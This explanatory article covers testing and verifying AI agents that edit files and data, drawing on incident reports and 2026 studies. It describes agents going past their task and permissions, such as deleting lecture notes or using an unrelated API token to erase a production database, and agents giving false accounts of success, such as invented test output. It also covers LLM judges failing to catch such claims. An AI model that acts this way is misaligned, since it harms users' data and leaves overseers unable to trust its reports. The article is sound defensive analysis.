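# Testing AI agents that change files and data, and verifying their work

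## What these agents do and how data gets lost

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools may include a file editor or a shell, a program that runs typed commands. People now use agents to sort folders, rename files, correct documents and update databases. These tasks change live data, meaning the files and records people rely on rather than test copies. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the contents may be impossible to recover, whereas someone can read a bad paragraph and discard it. To use such an agent safely, people therefore need to test it before giving it access to live data, and afterwards check what it changed.

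In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. He came back to a message, quoted in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, saying that the agent had deleted his final syllabus for fall 2026 and "all top-level Class N 2023 notes by accident", and had not restored them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire ...* describes the job as renumbering pages, but the numbers were probably references to pages in a book, because the agent's message mentions one wrong "cite", page 485 instead of 484. The agent had not corrected that cite either.

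Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. According to *Claude's Mistake Erased a Professor's Year of Lecture Notes*, a Bengali report by Prothom Alo, he had never told the agent to organise or rearrange anything. The report adds that he did not say which version of Claude he was using and that nobody knows why it deleted the files. The coverage relies on Baude's posts on X and his screenshot of the agent's own account. These are thin evidence about the cause, but the loss itself is clear enough, since he had to restore the files.

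### The agent loop and its guardrails

A program called the harness runs the model's tool calls, so the model never accesses the disk directly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The user starts a session in a project folder and types a task. The harness sends the task to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness may ask the user to approve the call. It then runs the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the model issues the next call. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds, and every call runs with the user's own privileges on the machine.

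The model's only information about what a command did is the text that comes back. If a command deletes forty files and prints nothing, the model continues as though the files were still there, unless it makes another call to check the folder.

Harnesses give agents built-in tools for common file operations, such as reading, writing and searching, and a shell tool that runs any command. Three guardrails apply to these tools.

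The harness contains the code for the agent's built-in tools, so it can check each call against a policy for the file path and allow it, deny it or ask the user. Shell commands bypass these checks, so an agent that is denied a file through the built-in reader can often still print it with `cat`.

To close that gap, most harnesses also filter shell commands by matching their text against patterns. But the text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do. A rule against `rm`, the standard delete command, does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, and a harmless-looking build command can run a script that does anything.

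The last guardrail is a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The operating system enforces this limit, so the agent cannot get around it by rewording a command. But legitimate work often needs files outside the sandbox, and when a sandboxed command fails, several harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox. The agent can also still delete anything it can write to inside the sandbox.

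Defaults vary widely between products, and vendors change them, so the settings that Zhong and colleagues recorded in 2026 may be out of date. The second and third columns apply only to built-in tools.

| Harness | Writing inside the project | Access outside the project | Default shell filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks | asks | about 150 rules | user must switch it on |
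| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, denies writing | 120 rules | on, with an offer to rerun outside |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | 10 rules | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks | denies | 75 rules | user must switch it on |
| Cursor | allows | allows | none | on, with an offer to rerun outside |
| VS Code Copilot | asks | denies | 122 rules | user must switch it on |

These safeguards protect files outside the project folder better than files inside it. That is a poor fit for a tidying job, where the files at risk are the ones the user has asked the agent to work on. No default in the table distinguishes the lecture notes an agent should edit from a syllabus in the same folder.

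### How ordinary operations lose data

Data loss often produces no error message, because the command runs as written and finishes normally. The user reports that Zhong and colleagues' paper draws on include many examples, and people typing commands by hand have lost data in the same ways for decades.

Moving a file can destroy another file. On Linux and macOS the `mv` command, by default, replaces an existing file of the same name without asking. Suppose an agent gathers scans from twelve folders into one, and each folder contains a `scan001.pdf`. Twelve moves succeed and one file remains. (YoloFS, the experimental filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, logs what each rename overwrote along with the rename itself.)

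Links cause a different kind of accident. A link is an entry in one folder that points to another folder elsewhere. When a recursive delete, which removes a folder and everything beneath it, reaches a link, the standard Linux `rm` removes only the link, but some tools also delete what it points to. In one report, Claude Code was deleting spare working copies of a project on Windows when it followed the junctions (a type of Windows link) inside them and permanently deleted folders from the user's profile.

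Quoting errors can also delete the wrong files. The shell splits a command at spaces and expands certain characters before the program receives it. Without quotation marks, a command to delete the folder `Old Notes` becomes a command to delete `Old` and `Notes`, so a separate folder called `Notes` is deleted if it exists. The tilde is more dangerous because the shell reads `~` as the user's home directory. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and wiped the home directory. Another, in Cursor, passed a path with square brackets to a PowerShell delete command, which treated the brackets as wildcards, and the user lost the contents of an entire drive. A third report describes a Windows delete command with broken quoting that removed more than 350 GB, although the user had switched on Cursor's protections against deleting files and changing external files.

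A correct command can do just as much damage if it runs in the wrong folder. In one case, `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder, was meant for a subfolder of build products. After the user interrupted the session, the shell lost track of its current folder, and the command ran at the top of the project instead.

Partial writes are harder to spot because the file is still there with the right name. Agents tend to read long files in pieces. If an agent then saves one piece with a tool that replaces the whole file, the rest is lost. A Gemini CLI user reported this happening with large files, and the agent made it worse by trying to recover with `git checkout`, which can discard changes not yet saved to the project's history. In another report, an agent called Cline overwrote an entire credentials file with a single variable. Codex on Windows garbled accented characters and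 emojis by saving text in the wrong encoding.

Cloud storage services such as iCloud can leave an empty placeholder on the disk for a file whose contents are on a server. Cowork, an Anthropic agent product, copied a set of these placeholders and then deleted the originals, which destroyed 110 legal documents. Counting the copies could have missed the problem, but checking their sizes would have revealed it, because they were all zero bytes.

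### What 290 public reports show

These cases come from the first systematic study of the problem. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, so Baude's case is not among them. Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues, which are bug reports filed by users. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

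The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (a demonstrated way to attack the agent) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated impact). They read 100 reports by hand to work out the labels, had an agent label all 290, and compared its results with their own on the first 100. They then reviewed the agent's output by hand while refining the definitions. This method is reasonable, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent and the researchers agreed.

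The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports where the relevant fact is unknown. Bad writes were the most common operation, at 44%. In these, agents replaced source files with stubs, emptied files or overwrote real content with invented data. Deletion accounted for 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, for 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Nearly a quarter of the 207 are demonstrations of attacks, so the share for leaks in particular is weak evidence of what agents do when nobody is attacking them.

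The most useful finding for test designers is how the agents reacted after causing harm. In 68% of the cases where the reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, as Baude's agent did. In the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as fake test results or made-up recovery steps. The paper calls this lying. A false statement in a chat log doesn't prove intent, but the distinction matters little to the person who has lost the files. Some of these false accounts are cases of false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the files shows otherwise.

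Recovery depended on luck and the user's prior habits. Of the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to reverse and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The other 40% ended in total loss (23%) or partial loss (17%), typically of work that the user had not yet saved to version control. Baude was among the luckier users because he had Dropbox.

For the causes, the study goes back to all 290 reports and allows several causes per report, so the totals overlap.

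| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | failure of a guardrail (147); policy too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | automatic approval of everything (80); approval prompt that hid the effect (31) |

Some wrong actions by the model were plain misuse of a tool, as with the tilde, but more often the model pursued the wrong goal or went too far in pursuing the right one. One user asked an agent to delete the files it had created and lost all the project's code. Another lost years of teaching resources when an agent reorganised a folder and deleted the files it could not categorise instead of archiving them. In 38 reports the model ignored a written instruction that was still in its working text. In 28 the harness had dropped the instruction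 when it compressed a long session to fit the model's limited working text, so a better model could not have followed it either.

The harness and the user tend to fail together. Strict settings produce so many approval prompts, sometimes hundreds in a session, that people approve everything or switch the prompts off. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The prompts can also give the user too little information to judge a command. A request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do, and one Codex prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands.

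The counts support the claim that all three parties contribute to data loss, and that fixing one of them would still leave many ways to lose a file. They don't show that harnesses are the main cause, although harnesses account for 218 reports and the model for 168. Issue trackers are where people complain about harnesses, and many of the 83 weaknesses are complaints about prompts that keep reappearing or sandboxes that block legitimate work, with no data lost.

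The larger gap is that nobody knows how often these failures happen. The study counts reported failures but not the sessions that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate or to tell whether newer models do better. It also can't be used to rank products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but the paper does not adjust for how many people use each one or how readily they report problems in public.

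Public reports miss losses that nobody notices, so they probably understate damage that is hard to spot. A paragraph missing from the end of an old contract, unlike a wiped drive, may go unnoticed for years. In the study, 83% of users whose awareness is known saw the harm immediately, but people who haven't noticed a loss don't report it. Most reports also come from programmers, whose work often has a version history that a folder of contracts or lecture notes lacks.

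### From isolation to verification

Measuring an agent's failure rate for a particular job requires counting runs as well as failures, and those runs should not use files that matter. The first step is therefore to isolate the agent in a staging environment, a copy of the working system used for tests, with no connection to the live data. For Baude's job, that could be as simple as a copy of his teaching folder on a separate account, disconnected from Dropbox so that deletions could not spread to the originals.

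The next step is a rehearsal, a full run of the job on test data. A snapshot, a saved state of files or a database that can be restored, lets the tester repeat the job from the same starting point. The tester then scores each run based on the files it leaves behind, using hashes to find what changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice different contents produce different hashes. Comparing hashes from before and after the run therefore identifies every file that changed, without anyone having to open them.

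The agent gets live data only after that, starting with a small batch and a fresh backup before it moves on to the whole folder. Verification comes last and uses the same kind of evidence as the rehearsal. For a job like Baude's, the test is easy to write down: the notes differ only in their page numbers, every other file has the same hash as before the agent started, and no files are missing.

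## Why an agent's own report of success is not a check

The check proposed for Baude's notes uses only the files. The agent's closing message is quicker to read and usually right, but the agent writes it from the text its tools returned and from its own earlier output, and either can be wrong about what is on the disk.

### The Gemini CLI loss, command by command

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". He later published an account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and filed a bug report with a log of the session. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database summarises the bug report.

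The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed to create a new folder and move the files there, according to a press report filed with the AI Incident Database entry. With invented file names, the sequence runs like this:

1. `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` fails, so the folder does not exist. The agent carries on as if it did.
2. `move a.py "..\anuraag_xyz project"` should put `a.py` inside the folder. Because there is no such folder, Windows takes the last part of the path as a new file name. It moves `a.py` up one level, renames it `anuraag_xyz project`, and reports that it moved one file.
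3. `move b.py "..\anuraag_xyz project"` does the same. A file of that name now exists, and `b.py` replaces it, which destroys `a.py`.
4. Each later move destroys the file before it. One file survives, under the name meant for the folder.

Windows normally asks before `move` overwrites a file if a person types the command, but not if a batch script runs it. The sequence of events therefore also depends on how Gemini CLI ran its commands. The evidence is Gupta's report and log, and the database entry describes the cause as an allegation.

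Listing the parent folder after step 1 would have prevented the loss by showing that the new folder was missing. Even after step 2 the agent could have recovered, since `a.py` was intact under a strange name. But it needed to check specifically for a folder. A test for whether anything called "anuraag_xyz project" existed would have passed after step 2, because a file had that name. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua reports that Gupta partly blamed the lack of a validation cycle.

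The agent eventually reported its failure in a long message, which is quoted in a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage. It guessed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". If Gupta's account is right, the second guess was wrong, because all but one of the files no longer existed. A user who believed the message would have gone looking for them.

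A Cursor user described a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script for bash but ran it in zsh, and the files overwrote each other. The user says the agent never compared file counts or checked for duplicate target names. Checking for duplicates before renaming would have prevented the loss, while comparing counts afterwards would only have revealed it.

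### Reported work that was not on the disk

Gupta's agent did run commands that moved files. *Antigravity bug* (2026), one user's report about another Google coding tool, describes an agent that said it had done work, but the user could find almost no trace of it.

The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then said that the feature was finished and the tests were passing, and included the test output in its summary. The user searched the whole disk for the two new files, looked for recently modified files, and read the project's version history, but found neither new file. One of them was supposed to contain the tests. The user first wrote that none of the claimed changes had reached the disk, but later acknowledged that one edit was partly there.

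When the user showed it this evidence, the agent replied that its edits had been waiting in a temporary layer for approval and that it had invented the test output. That explanation may be true, but it comes from the same agent that wrote the false summary. The user also reports two earlier incidents within five days, both of which they discovered by checking directly. In one, the agent called a service "active" while the service was stuck in a restart loop. In the other, it listed six items as written, but three were empty skeletons.

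Agents have also falsely reported success in controlled tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks and had people review a tenth of the recorded runs. Some agents said they had sent a message or uploaded a file without calling the tool to do so. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked "Pay" and claimed to see a confirmation that never appeared. It then created calendar events from reservation details it had not seen either, so the false claim led to incorrect calendar data. The study was about leaks of sensitive data and does not report how often agents made such false claims.

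### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, estimates the rate of false success from two published collections of recorded runs. The first comes from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. One language model plays the customer, and another handles the request by calling tools that change a database. A program then compares the database's final state with the state the task called for, so the agent's own report does not affect whether the run passes.

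The collection holds 9,876 runs by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the agent's last message. He counted a failure as a false success if the message had wording such as "successfully" or "has been" and nothing like "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". There were 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages matched both lists of phrases or neither.

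The last column below is an estimate from these counts. It assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and it leaves out the 361 ambiguous messages.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs that failed | False success, as a share of failures | False claims, as a share of all success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 22% | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 22% | 47% | about 12% |
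| Telecom | 4,050 | 11% | 3% | under 1% |
| All | 9,876 | 18% | 36% | about 7% |

The two right-hand columns measure different things, and someone who has just read "all done" needs the last one. In airline and retail tasks, the chance that a run failed drops from 22% to 11 or 12% when the agent claims success. A claim of success is therefore some evidence, but about one in eight or nine such claims is false, and the reader can't tell which from the message alone.

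In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act and see whether the fix worked. Advani suggests that this may explain the low rate of false successes, but presents it as a hypothesis because only one group of tasks works this way and it contains just 15 false successes.

The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model: 13% for GPT-5.2, 30 to 35% for two Claude 4.5 models, 40 to 50% for the Gemini and GLM models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before answering, but in the failed runs it tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking. A model that rarely fails can have a high share of false successes and still make few false claims.

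The second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and automated tests check the databases. Advani looked at 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had filled in the field. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (76%). The rate ranged from 67% to 89% across the four models tested, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. All four were superseded long ago, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

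Advani left out two other AppWorld agent designs because they wrote "success" all 2,602 times they filled in the field for reporting success or failure. Anyone monitoring them by that field would have recorded no failures.

This is a single-author workshop paper, and its phrase matching can count a true statement as a false success. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong reservation and writes "your reservation has been cancelled", the statement is true, but the method counts a false success because the task failed. A hand check of 200 runs agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time, though it may not have distinguished such cases from false statements. The tau2-bench figures are therefore better read as how often agents sound finished in failed runs than as how often they make false statements. Either kind of message can lead a customer who relies on it to believe the task was done correctly.

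### Whether another model can catch it

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the record of a run and decide whether the agent finished the job. Advani tested five judges on 295 of the tau2-bench runs, using several prompts.

The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.0. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. GPT-4o, shown the full record, scored 0.49. Even when Advani gave the judges the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions, none scored above 0.63.

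Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Advani compared pairs of failed runs, where the agent claimed success in one and reported failure in the other. The judges rated the run with the false claim as more complete in 70 to 82% of pairs.

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and word pairs, and they scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they had not seen in training. They are also far faster than a judge. But classifiers trained on airline tasks scored only about 0.7 on retail tasks, as did those trained on retail tasks and tested on airline ones, so someone with a new kind of job would first need labelled examples from it.

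Two of the paper's comparisons unfairly favor the classifiers. In one, the paper reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. In a set of 200 runs with 95 false successes, flagging 10% means flagging 20 runs, so even a perfect judge could catch only 21% of the false successes.

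The AppWorld comparison, in which the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, has a different problem. Both groups consist of failed runs, so a perfect judge of whether the task was completed would answer no every time and score 0.5. The classifier learned to distinguish failed runs in which the agent reported "success" from those in which it reported "fail", which the status field already shows.

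The 0.64 result still holds for judges of that generation, though newer ones may do better. But all of these methods use only the record of the run, without checking the database. When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the classifier misclassified a fifth of them. Advani recommends using classifiers only to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the state directly where the stakes are high.

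### Checking before retrying

The agent can also check the state of the files or data during the run. This requires a postcondition for each operation, a statement that must be true of the files or data once the operation has succeeded. In Gupta's case, the postcondition would have been "a folder with this name exists here".

Postconditions matter most when a tool's response is misleading. A tool can report success after doing only part of the work. It can also do the work and then report an error. For example, a service may send an invoice but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. Retrying may then send the customer a second invoice, but if a timeout occurred because the request never arrived, the customer gets no invoice unless the agent retries.

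*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) explains why a better model cannot solve this by reasoning. After the timeout, the agent sees the same thing whether the system's state is "sent" or "not sent". It should stop in the first state and retry in the second, but it has no basis for telling them apart, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. A stronger model can guess better which state is more likely, but it cannot be sure.

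An agent that doesn't know whether an operation succeeded can check with a read that distinguishes the two outcomes, such as looking up the invoice. It can also retry safely if repeating the operation has no further effect. Saving a complete file twice leaves the same file, but adding a line to a ledger twice leaves an extra line. Some services prevent such duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label the agent sends with every attempt at the same operation so that the service can recognise a repeat and apply it only once.

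In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested both ideas together by putting a layer of code between the model and its tools. After an unclear response, the code waits, then runs a read-only check of the postcondition. If the check returns true, the code reports success. If it returns false, the code retries with the same key. If it returns unknown, the code waits and checks again, because some systems take a moment to show a change.

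The researchers ran a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks: activating a customer account and recording an invoice. They injected faults at three levels, with a 5%, 20% or 35% chance of a timeout, and ran each combination 25 times. "Blind" in the table means retrying without a check.

| Task | Faults | Success, blind | Success, checked | Repeated actions, blind | Repeated actions, checked |
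|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The drop in repeated actions is large, but the comparison favors a large drop because the researchers had told the blind agent to retry without checking. They also call the drop statistically significant in every setting, although two of the six results narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622).

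A separate run on the customer task tested how much checking and retrying each contributed. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, checking and then retrying about 72%, and checking without retrying about 80%. The samples were small, so the last two rates may not differ, but checking clearly contributed more than retrying.

Wang compared agents with and without access to such a check, keeping the task, the fault and the model the same. In these tests the tool's response was deliberately wrong about the outcome. Across 144 matched pairs of runs, access to the check cut incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid the false claims the test was designed to provoke.

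The cautious model still needed support from the tools. In another test, Wang interrupted a task partway through, and all three models recovered every time when the tools could resume the task but never when that ability was removed. Wang caused all of these faults deliberately, so the results show how much a mechanism helps when a fault occurs but not how often faults occur in ordinary use.

### Why the final result needs its own check

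Even an agent that checks every step can end with the wrong result. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark gave the general reason in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), using the example of copying a file from one computer to another.

The first computer reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network in small packets. The second computer reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. A disk can misread the file, a bug can scramble data as a program copies it, memory can fail, the network can lose a packet, and either machine can crash. Engineers could add a safeguard at each point, but even a perfectly reliable network would not prevent disk errors.

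The solution is to check the copy at the end. The second computer reads the finished file back from its disk, computes a checksum, which serves the same purpose as a hash, and compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the copy starts again. This comparison covers every step, including failures nobody thought of. The transfer needs it even when there are safeguards along the way, so those safeguards only reduce the number of repeats.

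The paper describes a network at MIT that checked every packet on each link between machines, so programmers assumed transfers were reliable. One machine in the middle developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data internally, after one link's check and before the next. Over time this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts to repair them.

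The agent described earlier gathers twelve files, all called `scan001.pdf`, into one folder. After each move it could check that the file is in the new folder with the right contents, and all twelve checks would pass. Only a count at the end would show that eleven files are gone, each overwritten by the next.

In the 1984 example, a failed copy can start again because the original is still there, but a file agent that moves or deletes a file does not leave the original in place. If a final check then finds that scans are missing, the job cannot be repeated unless someone has a backup. Step-by-step checks are therefore more useful for a file agent than in the 1984 example, because they can stop the run before the second file overwrites the first.

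The final check should also run outside the agent, as a script that sends its output straight to the person. If the agent runs the check, the person should read the output in the harness's log, not in the agent's summary. In the Antigravity report, the suspect test results appeared in the agent's own write-up.

A final check tests only the conditions written into it. In the study by Mansoor and colleagues, the protected agent succeeded in every customer run at the highest fault level but repeated an action in 20% of them. The task called for exactly one welcome message, but the postcondition given in the paper tests the customer's status and activation time and does not count messages.

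### If agents become more honest

Some newer models report more cautiously, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Wang's tests. Agents have also admitted to serious damage, as Baude's did. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe posted an agent's admission that it had wiped a web application's whole folder, although nobody outside the conversation appears to have checked the claim.

More honest reporting by agents helps users. If an agent reports within minutes that it deleted data, its user has a chance to stop work and restore a backup before anything else overwrites the data. Fewer users will also keep working with damaged files after a false report of success.

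But an honest agent can still be wrong, because it can only report what it has observed. Gupta's agent may have sincerely treated the folder as real.

An agent that reports accurately on one kind of job also may not do so on another. The same eight models in Advani's study falsely reported success in 3% of failed telecom runs and 47% of failed retail runs. To know how far to trust an agent's reports about renaming contracts, someone would have to compare many of them with the actual files, which is the work that trusting the reports was supposed to save.

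An agent's report is still useful as a list of claims to test. If an agent says it renamed 40 files and deleted three duplicates, the user can count the new names and confirm that an identical copy of each deleted file still exists. Testing those claims won't reveal changes the agent left out of its report. To find them, the user needs to list every file before the run and compare that list with the files afterward.

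## Separating the test environment from live data

Comparing files before and after a run reveals damage but doesn't prevent it, so an agent's first runs should happen where it cannot reach live data. Giving the agent a copy of the files and telling it to stay inside that copy is not enough. In two cases from 2026, an agent working in a test environment destroyed live data.

### A test copy with 614 ways out

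In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-option data. He had told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone.

Ten of the jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment, which the developer called a mirror, and this required clearing out the old one. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions (Windows links between folders) that led to the live working files.

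Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači* describes an agent that wrote its own Python script to delete an old mirror. The script was supposed to skip symbolic links, but Windows treats junctions as a separate type of link, so the script followed them like ordinary folders and deleted what it found. It deleted 55,550 files, though only the 7,332 in the mirror were meant to be removed.

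The script also wrecked the project's version history by deleting three folders that Git, the version-control program, needs. One of them, `.git/objects`, held the contents of saved files. The index, Git's list of tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths, but Git could no longer restore those files.

The agent noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message. Most people who replied on Reddit blamed him for not keeping a copy of the repository on a remote server. A remote copy would have restored whatever he had committed and pushed, but the index listed far fewer files than the script deleted. Some of the unlisted files were Git's own object files, and others may have been data that Git never tracked. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, a Turkish report, found no firm information on how much he recovered.

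All of these reports are based on one Reddit post, which had disappeared by September 25, when TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* described the loss as alleged. If the developer's account is right, the instruction to work on copies could not have prevented the loss, because deleting the old copy was part of the job and the script didn't detect where the copy ended.

### Finding links and mounted folders

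Test copies often contain links and mounted folders, which save disk space by making a file or folder available in a second place. In the commands below, `copy` stands for the path of the test copy.

| Type | What it is | What deleting does | What editing does | How to list it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | an entry holding the path of a file or folder, possibly on another disk | removes the link, unless the tool follows it | changes the original | `find copy -type l -ls`; on Windows `dir copy /AL /S` |
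| Junction | a Windows link from one folder to another on the same computer | removes the link, unless the tool follows it | changes the original | `dir copy /AL /S` |
| Hard link | a second name for the same file contents on the same disk | removes one name and leaves the contents under the other | changes both, if the program overwrites the contents in place | `find copy -type f -links +1`; on Windows `fsutil hardlink list` for each file |
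| Mounted folder | a folder where another disk, a network share or part of another system appears | deletes the real contents | changes the real contents | `findmnt` on Linux; `mountvol` on Windows for disks |

A link is harmless if it leads to another place inside the copy. The ones to remove are those whose target lies outside.

Many connections between a test copy and live data come from the copying itself. On Linux and macOS, `cp -R` copies a symbolic link as a link. If the link holds a full path, such as `/home/anna/contracts`, the copied link still leads to the live contracts. The command `cp -RL` copies the contents of the linked folder instead. This copy takes up more space but has no symbolic links to the live files.

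Hard links are harder to notice because each one looks like an ordinary file. Some backup and copying tools use them to avoid storing the same contents twice. An agent can delete a hard-linked "copy" of a contract without affecting the original, so a trial deletion doesn't show that edits are safe. If the agent corrects a date in that copy, the live contract may change too, depending on how the program saves files. Many programs write a new file and swap it in, which breaks the link and leaves the original unchanged, but others overwrite the contents that both files share.

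A script that deletes files needs to check for each type of link separately. Python's usual check, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and Python had no matching check for junctions until version 3.12. That gap would explain the September case, although the news reports do not include the script.

Symbolic links can also mislead an agent that is looking for duplicates. *The Symlink Trap*, a blog post, describes a clean-up script that compared files by their contents. Python follows symbolic links when it opens a file, so the script compared a file with itself and treated the two paths as duplicates. The post recommends skipping symbolic links in such comparisons.

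Removing the existing links before a run doesn't stop the agent from creating new ones or using a path outside the copy. In December 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) quoted the command Claude Code had used to delete most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, and the last is the user's entire home folder. The agent's starting folder did not limit what the command could delete. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which sells container software, adds that the command deleted the Mac's password store, so Claude Code could no longer log in.

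### One call from a staging environment

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database while working on a routine task in the staging environment. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

The founder, Jer Crane, published the most detailed account. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

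1. The agent ran into a problem with mismatched credentials in staging.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that works like a password when one program sends requests to another. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
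4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from guessing and from running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

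In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

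Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a help-forum thread about a volume deleted on April 13. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API requests.

The published dates conflict, as do the accounts of the recovery, mostly because they describe different moments. Crane wrote that the deletion happened on Friday, April 24. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, is filed under April 27. The entry also mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote his post roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when his customers were already running on an old backup.

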